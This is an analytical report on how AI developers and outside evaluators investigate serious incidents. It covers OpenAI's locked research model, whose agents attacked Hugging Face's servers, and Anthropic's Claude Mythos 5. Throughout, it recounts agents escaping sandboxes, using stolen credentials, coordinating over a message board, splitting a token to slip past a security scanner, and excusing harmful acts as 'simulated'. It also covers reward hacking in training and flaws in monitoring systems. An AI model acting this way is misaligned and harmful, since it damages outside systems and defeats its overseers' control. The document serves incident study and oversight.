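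All of this can be reversed. The technical report mentions re-enabling models for particular workloads in restricted environments, with monitoring and review. It doesn't specify whether this applies to the internal research model, and it gives no date. The model was still closed on August 26, when OpenAI and METR published their reports. There has been no public sign since then that OpenAI has restored access, though the company might not have announced it.

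The dates suggest that OpenAI did not lock down the model to keep METR out. OpenAI had locked down the weights by July 23. METR published its call for outsiders to be able to run every model involved in an incident on July 28, and the two agreed on terms on July 29. But METR was still working at OpenAI in mid-August, and by then OpenAI had twice widened the set of transcripts it shared. OpenAI could also have allowed a few supervised tests of the model. METR doesn't say whether it asked for any.

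### What nobody could test

Some tests can be done on recordings, without access to the model. OpenAI ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect, on recorded runs from the incident. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. But investigators need a running model to see what it does after an action is blocked, because it may try again. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be highly persistent, and Claude Mythos 5 often tried a similar action when Anthropic's classifier blocked it.

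The lock also leaves open whether agents were following each other or would have acted anyway. OpenAI describes an agent that sought to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

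OpenAI presents this as one agent manipulating another, and it is building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That remedy makes sense if the message caused the agent to continue, but it would do little if the agent would have decided to continue anyway. An investigator could test this at little expense by resuming the run from the pause a hundred times with the message and a hundred times without it, and comparing how often the agent continues.

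The agents' failure to alert anyone is a similar case. In the few transcripts where an agent considered reporting the attack, METR's AI analyst found that some agents thought it wasn't their task and others saw no easy way to report it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." If the lack of an easy way to report was the obstacle, developers could give every agent a button that alerts a person. With the model available, investigators could add the button to the same situations and count how often agents pressed it.

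Investigators also can't find out how firm the agents' remaining limits were. One agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers. It did neither, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen credentials. The transcript can't show whether it would have deleted a server if that had been the only way to learn about the scorer. METR's agreed scope excluded the question of more serious harm, so the lock on the model is only one reason it remains unanswered.

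METR suggests several reasons why the agents may not have disguised their reasoning, but it could not test them. OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought, training may have taught the agents that scorers don't look there, or the agents may have been influenced by something they read in the paper on the benchmark. An investigator could remove the paper from a transcript, rerun the model, and see whether the agents still assumed that scorers would not look at their reasoning. This matters because OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agents left their reasoning undisguised only because of how one paper described one scorer, a different description might lead them to disguise it and undermine the monitoring.

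METR also noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them. Showing such messages to the internal research model and to unrelated models would test that explanation. If the unrelated models understood much less, a developer would have reason to doubt whether those models could monitor a group of such agents.

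OpenAI says a key driver of the Hugging Face attack was the lack of a safe way to give up, and it is changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is broken. Anthropic has tested a simple version of this remedy on its own research model, and it worked well when Anthropic offered the way out early. Nobody has published a test of it on the model that led the attack.

OpenAI reports a drop of more than 99% in its test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task, but it doesn't name the model it tested. It could have used the internal research model only in the few days before July 25, when it stopped all use of that model, so the result more likely comes from another one. The technical report also credits the drop to ChatGPT's software in one place and to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Readers therefore can't tell whether the remedy would have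 restrained the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute

GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious substitute. It took part in the attack, it is similar in scale to the internal research model, and outsiders can run it. OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual restrictions, which METR used to read transcripts. METR doesn't report trying to replicate the incident with it.

The case against it comes partly from OpenAI. On July 19 a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. That model belongs to the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next flagship. OpenAI distinguishes the two by their different post-training, the later stage of training "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". The same argument applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal research model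 to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, partly while agents were using the earlier message board.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's share of METR's transcripts and its share of the attack gives a rough measure of how differently the two models behaved. If 5% of the roughly 700 attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, that makes about 35 agents, against 665 on the internal research model. Dividing by the number of transcripts from each model gives these rates:

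35 / 122 ≈ 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol

665 / 1,074 ≈ 62% for the internal research model

So an agent that had found the board was about twice as likely to join the attack if it ran on the internal research model. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded figures, and differences in budgets or starting times could explain some of the gap. It also doesn't show how likely each model was to find the board, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it launched on each.

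The records also contain more evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's willingness to join an attack than about its willingness to start one. Its agents reused an exploit and credentials that others had found, while OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to the internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore be a reasonable stand-in for the hundreds of agents that joined the attack, but a poor one for the agents that worked out how to start it.

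Investigators would learn much more from a positive result with such a substitute than from a negative one. If they showed GPT-5.6 Sol the message board as it stood on July 11 and it joined in most runs, they would know that a model can join without special training in persistence, which would be worrying in a product that OpenAI sells. If it mostly refused, that would be reassuring about GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would learn very little about the model that did most of the damage.

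Investigators could use records OpenAI already has to work out how good a substitute GPT-5.6 Sol is. They would match agents on the two models that had similar tasks, budgets and starting times, and compare what they did when they found the board. There would be few matches, because GPT-5.6 Sol has only 122 transcripts, but even a rough comparison would be better than assuming the models are alike. Investigators could also rehearse a replication on GPT-5.6 Sol to find its faults before anyone unlocked the other model, so that they could spend the supervised time on questions that require that model.

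### A model that OpenAI switched back on

OpenAI had handled another troublesome model quite differently earlier in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this unreleased model, which was designed to work unaided for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The model is probably not the internal research model, since OpenAI announced the mathematical result in about May and only began the training runs for the internal research model in May and June.

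The long-horizon model began to get around restrictions while a small number of staff were using it. In one evaluation, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

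OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It then tested the model again in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published the post on July 20.

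Nobody has reported this kind of test for the internal research model. Because the long-horizon model was running, it could respond to the new monitor and try something else. OpenAI cautions that the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour, because of randomness and because the company could not rebuild the environments perfectly.

The published results still lack detail. OpenAI gives neither the number of situations nor the share of actions caught, and its definition of low severity is too lenient. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model connected to other machines without good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees.

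OpenAI also reports that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access. It published this on the same day that it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, after weeks in which other models had been getting out of their sandboxes without the responsible leaders understanding what was happening. These events don't refute the claim, which concerns one closely watched model, but they show that the reliability of such a claim depends on the quality of the monitoring.

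There were good reasons to treat the internal research model more strictly. An unwanted post on GitHub is trivial compared with administrator access to another company's servers. The long-horizon model also had few users, while the Hugging Face attack came out of an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. These differences justify stricter test conditions, but they don't rule out a sufficiently safe test.

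### Retired models and promises to keep the weights

Ordinary retirement of a model can unintentionally prevent an investigation. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while lawsuits over people's conversations with it were still pending. Software developers still had access at that point, so outsiders could run a model with that name. But OpenAI had updated the version in ChatGPT several times under the same name, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because the model had become too flattering. Someone investigating a conversation from that week would need that version, since another could easily differ in the behavior under investigation. They would also need ChatGPT's instructions at the time and anything its memory feature had stored about the user.

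A promise to keep the weights of consumer models therefore needs to cover every version the public used. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in November 2025, when it committed to preserve the weights of all the models it has publicly released, and of those it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a report. Its reasons included the risk that models might act badly to avoid replacement, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own; incident investigation was not the main purpose.

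The promise clearly covers only some of the models in Anthropic's own incidents. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are released models. The January incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, and a promise to keep the released model may not cover earlier checkpoints. The unreleased research model is covered only if its internal use was "significant", which Anthropic doesn't define. Anthropic kept that model anyway and ran it again many times, so the unclear wording has done no harm in that case. But if OpenAI had made the same promise, it might not have covered the internal research model, which only a small number of staff used.

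A rule written for incidents would require a developer to keep the exact checkpoint, whether or not it had been released, once the developer learns that the model may have caused harm. Some legal duties to preserve evidence may have this effect, but a voluntary rule could apply before any lawyer is involved.

Anthropic's commitment also gives outsiders no right to use the weights it keeps. It assures an outside investigator only that the weights will still exist if Anthropic later agrees to a test, and it ends if the company goes out of business.

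### The case for leaving a model locked

The best argument for an indefinite suspension is that a suspended model can't repeat the harm. This argument was very strong in July, because agents had used previously unknown flaws to break out of environments that OpenAI considered secure, and had then taken control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI had no good reason to believe that the next sandbox would contain them.

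The argument weakens when the experiment gives the model nothing to attack. An investigator can load the weights on a machine with no network connection, show the model a recorded transcript and read what it would do next without running its commands. Anthropic similarly used invented tool outputs. Some risk remains, for example if people copy harmful code out of the facility, but far less than from launching thousands of agents with working tools. A group replication with real software would need much more caution, and it might be right to refuse one for years.

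Theft is a more lasting concern. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software would be valuable to criminals and governments, particularly without the safeguards of a commercial product. Keeping fewer copies and changing the keys make theft harder, and every supervised session requires decrypting the weights. But developers accept this risk every day for the models they use and sell, some of which are more capable. Running one old model on isolated machines for a few days would add little to that risk.

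Suspension also gives the developer time to repair its safeguards. This is a good reason for a temporary suspension but not an indefinite one, because it weakens as the repairs progress. By August 26 OpenAI was restarting some research under new controls. If those controls are good enough for its newest models, OpenAI should explain why they aren't good enough for a short study of an older one. There may be a reason, such as the older model being particularly skilled at escaping, but that would itself be an important finding.

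### What a lock costs

Anthropic's experience shows how much an investigation can lose without access to the model. The company first thought its models had believed their targets were simulated, but it gave up that explanation after experiments that required running the models again. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack is based on records from the incident and from training. It may well be right, but nobody has been able to test it with experiments like Anthropic's.

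OpenAI could use the locked internal research model to check its tests of newer models. A defender of the lock could reply that OpenAI never meant to release the model, so the public should care about how the next models behave. Testing remedies on those models is indeed more urgent, but a test that every new model passes is hard to interpret, because it might be unable to detect the problem. If the internal research model also passed a new test for unauthorised collaboration, OpenAI would know that the test didn't work. OpenAI already has a model that misbehaved on its own, whereas Anthropic had to train a badly behaved version of Claude Opus 4.8 on purpose to get such a check.

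Delay makes all of this harder. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and taken ExploitGym off its list of evaluations. Both steps were sensible, but they changed the environment in which the incident happened. The software that runs the model will change too, and some of the nine researchers METR interviewed in depth will eventually leave. A developer can limit these problems by saving a working copy of the software, prompts and settings with the weights, and running a short test to confirm that they work together before putting them in storage. It can also record what its staff remember. None of this is expensive, but it has to be done before the people involved leave.

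Locking a model can also shield its developer from scrutiny. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, which is a claim about how often such things happen. The most direct way to check that claim would be to run the model under slightly different conditions, and as long as nobody can do so, it remains largely unchallenged.

In OpenAI's defence, it shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and by its own account it closed the model to its own staff too. The early date of the lock also suggests the motive was containment. But a lock has the same effect whatever the motive. If developers can lock a model after every serious incident and never have to reopen it, some will eventually lock one for worse reasons, and outsiders won't be able to tell the difference.

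### Options between locked and running

A developer could allow some testing of a suspended model like this one without handing it back to its own researchers. Several arrangements would make this possible, but they are largely untried for such models.

| Option | Risk | Cost | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date for reviewing the lock | Almost none | A few days of senior staff time | Why the developer keeps the model locked | Proposal; OpenAI restored the long-horizon model after tests, with no published date |
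| A fixed list of experiments in an isolated facility | Low without live tools, higher with groups of agents | Machines, security staff and preparation | Rates, triggers and the effect of remedies | Developers have rerun their own models; proposal for outsiders and a locked model |
| Queries that the developer runs for outsiders | Low | Staff time | The same, if outsiders can trust the answers | Tried at OpenAI with records, not with the locked model |
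| Weights held by a third party | A second target for thieves | High if the third party also runs the model | Little by itself, but it protects later tests | Proposal |

The easiest first step is to set a review date. OpenAI says it will define who can approve restoring systems after a misalignment incident, and its board-level Safety and Security Committee could review the case. The review would need to consider access for study separately from a return to ordinary research. Otherwise, the committee might reasonably refuse to let staff use the model again without considering whether to allow a week of tests. The developer could still keep renewing the lock, so it should at least have to publish its reasons each time.

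A fixed list of experiments would reveal the most. It could start with the agent that paused before the "GO" message, the missing button for alerting a person, and the offer of a safe exit. Suppose investigators chose ten such moments and four versions of each, with 100 runs per version. That would make 4,000 runs, and 100 runs are enough to estimate a rate to within about ten percentage points. If each run read 200,000 tokens and wrote 5,000, the total would be

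4,000 × 205,000 = 820 million tokens

This would take about two minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest limit OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few isolated machines would be far slower, and these run lengths are only illustrative. Still, the cost of computing is clearly not the main obstacle, and preparation and security would cost more.

Fixing the list of experiments in advance has a drawback, because investigators often learn what to ask from their first results. METR's understanding changed on each of its three visits. A sensible list would leave some time unassigned, and a safety officer could approve or refuse new experiments on the spot.

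If OpenAI didn't want outsiders to use the model directly, its staff could run the queries for them. OpenAI already did something similar with the records when it looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that METR could check its timeline. A model's answers can mislead in more ways, because the developer might load the wrong checkpoint or use different settings, even by accident, and the outsiders would see only the output text.

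Investigators could catch some mistakes of this kind by having the loaded model score a transcript from the incident. On average, the model that wrote a text gives its tokens higher probabilities than other models do. Suppose the right model's probabilities were typically just 1% higher than those of a near relative. Over 10,000 tokens, the ratio between the two would be

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³

so even a tiny difference would show clearly. The model generates nothing during this check, which makes it about the safest use of the weights there is. It wouldn't stop a dishonest developer from making up the numbers, so an outsider should watch the machine that produces them.

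The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the weights when it puts them in secure storage. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so investigators could later confirm that they had the same weights. The developer would have to compute the hash from the unencrypted file, because changing the encryption key changes the encrypted one.

Custody by a third party addresses a different danger, that the developer might lose or delete the weights or go out of business. But a custodian could hold the weights without being able to run the model, as Solaiman and colleagues' distinction implies. To run it, the custodian would need suitable machines, the developer's software and security good enough to resist a government, and few organisations have all three.

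It could instead hold only an encrypted copy and part of the key. In the simplest form of secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, the developer treats the key as a number *K*, picks another number *a* at random, and gives each holder one point on a line:

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax*

One holder gets *f*(1) and the other gets *f*(2). In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Neither value alone reveals anything about the key, but together they give *K* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2). If the developer and the custodian each kept one share, and the developer destroyed the original key, neither could run the model without the other's share.

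The developer could still block every test by refusing to use its share. Giving a third share, *f*(3), to a regulator or another trusted body would prevent this, because any two shares can recover the key. Developers would probably resist, because two outsiders could then open one of their most valuable and dangerous files without their consent. They might accept this more readily for a single model after a serious incident than for all their models.

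## Tracing the behaviour back to training

Rerunning a model can show what sets off a behaviour, but not how the model came to have it. To learn that, investigators need the developer's training records, which they can search even when the model is locked. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched theirs after the incidents, concentrating on reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that training had rewarded conduct much like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, but now regrets one training decision.

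### How rewards teach unwanted habits

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that better attempts become more likely. Developers don't publish their exact methods, but in a common version the adjustment from one attempt is proportional to

(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *P*(attempt)

Here *R* is the attempt's reward and *b* is the average reward for that task. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. Training therefore makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

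A simple version of reinforcement learning reinforces a successful attempt as a whole. If an agent breaks a rule on its way to the right answer and the grader checks only the answer, the agent becomes more likely to break the rule again, even if breaking it didn't help.

Tasks without a legitimate solution are especially risky. Suppose a model attempts such a task ten times, scoring 0 on nine honest attempts and 1 on the one where it cheats. The average is 0.1, so *R* − *b* is 0.9 for the cheating attempt and −0.1 for each honest one. Cheating is the only way to score higher that the model can learn from this task. If the model doesn't find a way to cheat in any of the ten attempts, they all score the same and it learns nothing.

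OpenAI found real cases of this kind, including two in which training rewarded the agent. In one, an agent had to post on a practice social media site with a specified update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. In the other, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original library, which it then copied.

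A model uses the same weights in every setting, so a habit it learns in one can appear in another. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and believes that this led some agents to improvise ways of communicating when they didn't have the tool. One agent would leave a note on a shared service, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and realise that other agents were using the service. Anthropic suggests that its models may have become biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulated or have no contact with the real world.

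### Searching the training transcripts

The easiest way to look for such habits is to run a classifier over training transcripts that the developer has already saved. This doesn't require access to the model that produced them. The classifier can show that a behaviour occurred before the incident and roughly how often, and the reward records can show whether training rewarded it.

OpenAI reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs in this way. It found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the internal research model. In at least one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed the computing infrastructure around them for weaknesses. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, "rose sharply".

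OpenAI describes these increases but does not give the rates in its text. Its charts of probing and communication each cover a single training run, and the probing chart shows only "some part of training". The chart of serious communication has an expanded scale, so these cases were probably still rare at the end of the run.

The individual examples are strong evidence that training sometimes rewarded this kind of conduct. The rising rates are weaker evidence that those rewards caused the increase. The internal research model was training while agents were using the first message board. As more agents found the board, they would have shared more data even if the model's weights had not changed. Attempts may also have become longer during training, giving each agent more opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI doesn't say whether it adjusted for length.

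OpenAI also improved its monitors to catch more of the behaviour seen in the incident. This is a sensible way to look for earlier cases, but it favours behaviour that resembles the attack, so a different fault that also contributed could easily go unnoticed.

OpenAI describes the causes cautiously. Its summary post says reinforcement of complex cheating "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in the evaluations. The technical report says the improvised channels in training "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident to the agents. Both claims are plausible, but a search of transcripts can't establish either.

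Training is only part of the explanation. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can use, and agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board, possibly in part because they had more time to find it. The same weights behaved differently under different conditions, so investigators looking for causes have to examine the evaluation as well as the training.

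Anthropic searched its training transcripts for cases in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then violated it. Its classifier flagged about 2% to 4% of episodes across five models. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 cases, the model's excuse was that the tests wouldn't check. None of the flagged episodes was nearly as severe as the Mythos 5 incident.

Anthropic found a closer match when it searched for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused because the environment was simulated. These occurred in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in a group of computer-use tasks. Some of these tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The model invented data, guessed many passwords and reset other accounts. In one episode it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox. The environments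 were simulated, but the same excuse would be dangerous in a real one. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments.

Behaviour this rare is difficult to measure. A million episodes would contain about 250 cases. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. (These error rates are invented.) It would flag 225 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If the behaviour then became twice as common, the total would rise from 1,225 to 1,450, an increase of only 18%. Someone has to check a sample of the flagged cases by hand, or the false alarms could hide a real trend.

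Anthropic concludes that its training doesn't seem to encourage biased reasoning directly, because the rates did not increase as training went on. For Mythos 5, the milder form fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. This is reasonable evidence against a strong overall incentive, but some tasks could still have rewarded the behaviour while others discouraged it. A more direct test, which Anthropic doesn't report, would compare the rewards of attempts with and without biased reasoning at the same task. Because the classifier looks for reasoning that the model wrote down, a falling rate could also mean that the model had stopped writing down its biased reasoning.

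### Comparing checkpoints

Testing saved checkpoints from different dates takes more work, because someone has to run each one on the same tasks, but it separates changes in the model from changes in its surroundings. For example, OpenAI could give checkpoints from the beginning and end of a training run the same server with the same notes on it. If the later checkpoint shared data much more often, the growth of the original message board could not explain the difference. OpenAI has not published such a test.

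The date a behaviour appears is only a clue to its cause. A developer may change the tasks, the rewards and the length of attempts between two checkpoints, and any of these changes could be responsible.

Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that had led Mythos 5 and other models to reason in biased ways. It ran each scenario five times per checkpoint, and an AI grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Opus 5's average improved from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.9 midway and 1.7 at the end, with most of the improvement in the first half. Claude Mythos 5.1 went from 1.9 to 1.6. Anthropic describes both models as improving during reinforcement learning, but Mythos 5.1 already scored well at the earliest checkpoint tested, so its low score must come mostly from training before that checkpoint.

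The final scores can also be set beside what Anthropic's classifiers found late in each model's training:

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score in tests | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning | Harmful acts excused as simulated, in certain computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4 | 2.1% | 0.081% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 | 2.0% | 0.14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 | 2.7% | 0.21% |
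| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 0.022% |

Opus 5 had higher rates than Mythos 5 on both training measures, yet it did much better in the tests. Counting mild excuses in training therefore seems a poor way to predict how a model will reason in a situation like the incident. Anthropic acknowledges that the connection is unclear.

It also calls Mythos 5 an anomaly in how often it excused destructive acts as simulated. That description depends largely on a rate of 0.65% early in its training, and Anthropic gives no early rate for any other model. By the end of training, Mythos 5's rate was lower than Opus 5's.

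The older models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.8, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9 in the tests. So biased reasoning has decreased overall, although Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of the four, but Mythos 5 was not the worst model on this test, so the test may miss whatever made that incident so severe. The scenarios could also make the newest models look better than they are, because Anthropic used ones that were already known to cause trouble for earlier models.

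### Examining activations

A model computes numbers called activations as it processes text. With the weights and the original transcript, investigators can recompute these activations and look for signs that the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. This can help them decide what kind of fault to look for in training. If Mythos 5 actually misread the evidence, a developer might train it to judge evidence better. That training would do little if the model had internally represented the systems as real and its written reasoning was an excuse.

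Anthropic used two tools on the Mythos 5 transcript. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Where the model called its environment simulated, words of doubt such as "probably" scored slightly higher than usual at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparison text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the descriptions included a sign that it was real.

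The difference in the first result is small. The second result, 19%, is more striking, but the tool's output is sometimes made up. Anthropic gives no comparable rate for an environment that really was simulated, and without that baseline it is hard to tell how many of the 44 signs are false.

Anthropic also looked for signs that models were rationalising when they answered follow-up questions. Its unreleased research model often said that it would not attack a real target and then continued anyway. The tool found stable signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable signs in answers where the model chose to stop. But only 15 of the answers to that question were left for comparison. At a rate of 10 in 210, there would be none among 15 answers about 48% of the time:

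(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 48%

Unless Anthropic compared many more answers, finding no signs there says very little.

Investigators could connect activations with training by applying the same tools to a series of checkpoints to see when the signs first appeared. Neither company has published such an analysis for its incident. Even a clear result would show only when the change happened, not which training tasks caused it.

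### Training the model again

Retraining the model without the suspect data, as in the ablations that METR proposed, is the most expensive method and the only one that changes the suspected cause. The developer can save money by starting the versions with and without that data from the same checkpoint, partway through training.

Retraining can also give misleading results. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts it learns from, so removing one group of tasks also changes its attempts at the others. Even two runs with the same tasks can differ by chance. To get convincing results, investigators would therefore need to train each version several times, which may be too expensive for a large model.

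Anthropic ran an experiment close to this, adding tasks rather than removing them. Its alignment environments are training tasks designed to teach a model appropriate limits. In some, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5, trained a new version from it with more of these environments, and compared that version with the released model:

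| Version | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | 5.2 |
| Trained further with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

This is the best evidence either company has published on the training causes of its incidents. Both versions came from the same checkpoint and took the same test, and their results differed greatly. That is good evidence that alignment environments reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests, although Anthropic reports only one version of each kind.

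The experiment provides less evidence about the decision that Anthropic regrets. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included a few early alignment environments. The second left them out, and its rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. In Anthropic's tests at the time, the second version was slightly less aligned, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the alignment environments made the model lazy.

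Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that removing the environments was a mistake, and thinks the removal likely contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. The first judgement seems right, given what the later experiment showed about such environments. The second is plausible but much less certain. The experiment used a broader set of environments than the few Anthropic removed, so it can't show how much those few would have helped. The penalty for asking questions is another possible cause, since a model that has learned not to ask may also be less likely to check whether it has permission.

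Anthropic could test the explanation more directly by giving both original versions the transcript from the Mythos 5 incident and comparing how often they continue the attack. It would need a third version, without the environments or the penalty, to separate the effects of the two changes.

The best experimental support for OpenAI's account also comes from Anthropic. When it tested models on a simulated Hugging Face, the only one that attacked was the version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. This shows that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to attack an outside system in a simulation, but not that cheating caused the real attack, which involved a different company's model and hundreds of agents working together.

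OpenAI has not published a retraining experiment of its own. Instead, for its newer models, it plans to put more examples of safe behaviour into pretraining (the first stage of training), filter out AI-generated data that could pass on bad habits, reward safe conduct more consistently, and set thresholds for intervening during a training run. Making these changes together makes sense for building a safer model. But if the next model behaves better, OpenAI won't know which change was responsible, or whether it had correctly identified the cause of the attack.

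### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood could not confirm any of OpenAI's findings about training, so OpenAI's account of the causes had no independent confirmation when OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on August 26. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

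METR's transcripts are consistent with that account, since they show agents that cheated persistently and were eager to help each other. But the transcripts come from the evaluation, after that training, and would look the same if the habits had come from somewhere else.

An outsider could check much of OpenAI's account without running the locked model. They would need the classifier's instructions, a random sample of flagged and unflagged training transcripts with their rewards, and the complete charts for every run that contributed to the model. The same charts for GPT-5.6 Sol would be particularly useful because its agents seem to have joined the attack less readily. If Sol had misbehaved just as much in training, the rising rates would explain the internal research model's behaviour less convincingly. OpenAI says improvised communication also appeared in the training of some other models,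 but doesn't name them.

Anthropic also did the training analysis itself, although an outside check may follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes METR's initial eight-week agreement to investigate the incidents, which covers transcripts from outside the incident period and conversations with staff who may share confidential information. Anthropic's announced terms don't mention retraining. METR does not appear to have published any findings by mid-October, when Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal systems similar to that of employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). If this access includes training records, METR could compare the rewards for attempts with and without biased reasoning, which would require no new training.

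## What external evaluators do, and on what terms

Outsiders who examine AI developers do several different jobs. Their reports are hard to judge unless readers know who chose the questions, what the evaluators could examine, and who could remove text before publication. A developer has a redaction right if it can remove non-public information from an outside report. The terms of such work varied widely in 2026, even among METR's own evaluations.

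### Kinds of external work

The most limited job is reviewing a developer's report on its own models. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of that argument. According to METR's full review, Anthropic also gave it internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR agreed that the risk was low and found the redactions justified on balance. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious.

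METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought Anthropic's alignment tests might be less sensitive than they seemed, because the model could have recognised them as tests. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A reviewer can do little about facts that the developer hasn't discovered. For example, METR's review of Opus 4.6 could not consider the January incident because Anthropic did not discover it until August. METR's conclusion was about catastrophes and might well have been the same if METR had known about the incident. But a reviewer working from the developer's report is much more likely to find a weak argument than to notice that an incident is missing.

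A security contractor investigates the break-in, usually for the company that hires it. CrowdStrike did this for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and the public knows its conclusions only through OpenAI. An invited incident investigator studies the model's behaviour and publishes under its own name, as METR and Redwood did in August.

Other evaluators test a single safeguard. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Earlier in the year, METR spent three weeks on a similar test at Anthropic and also found new vulnerabilities.

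An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for this role. According to Apollo, outsiders have usually tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The Hugging Face attack supports the points about harm before release and company procedures, since an unreleased model did most of the damage and OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue in June.

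Finally, some outsiders work without access to the developer. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its own systems before it knew whose model was responsible, and anyone can analyse the Claude Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic has published. These outsiders don't need an invitation that the developer could withdraw, and the developer cannot redact their work. But they see only what reaches their own systems or what the developer chooses to release.

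### The main engagements compared

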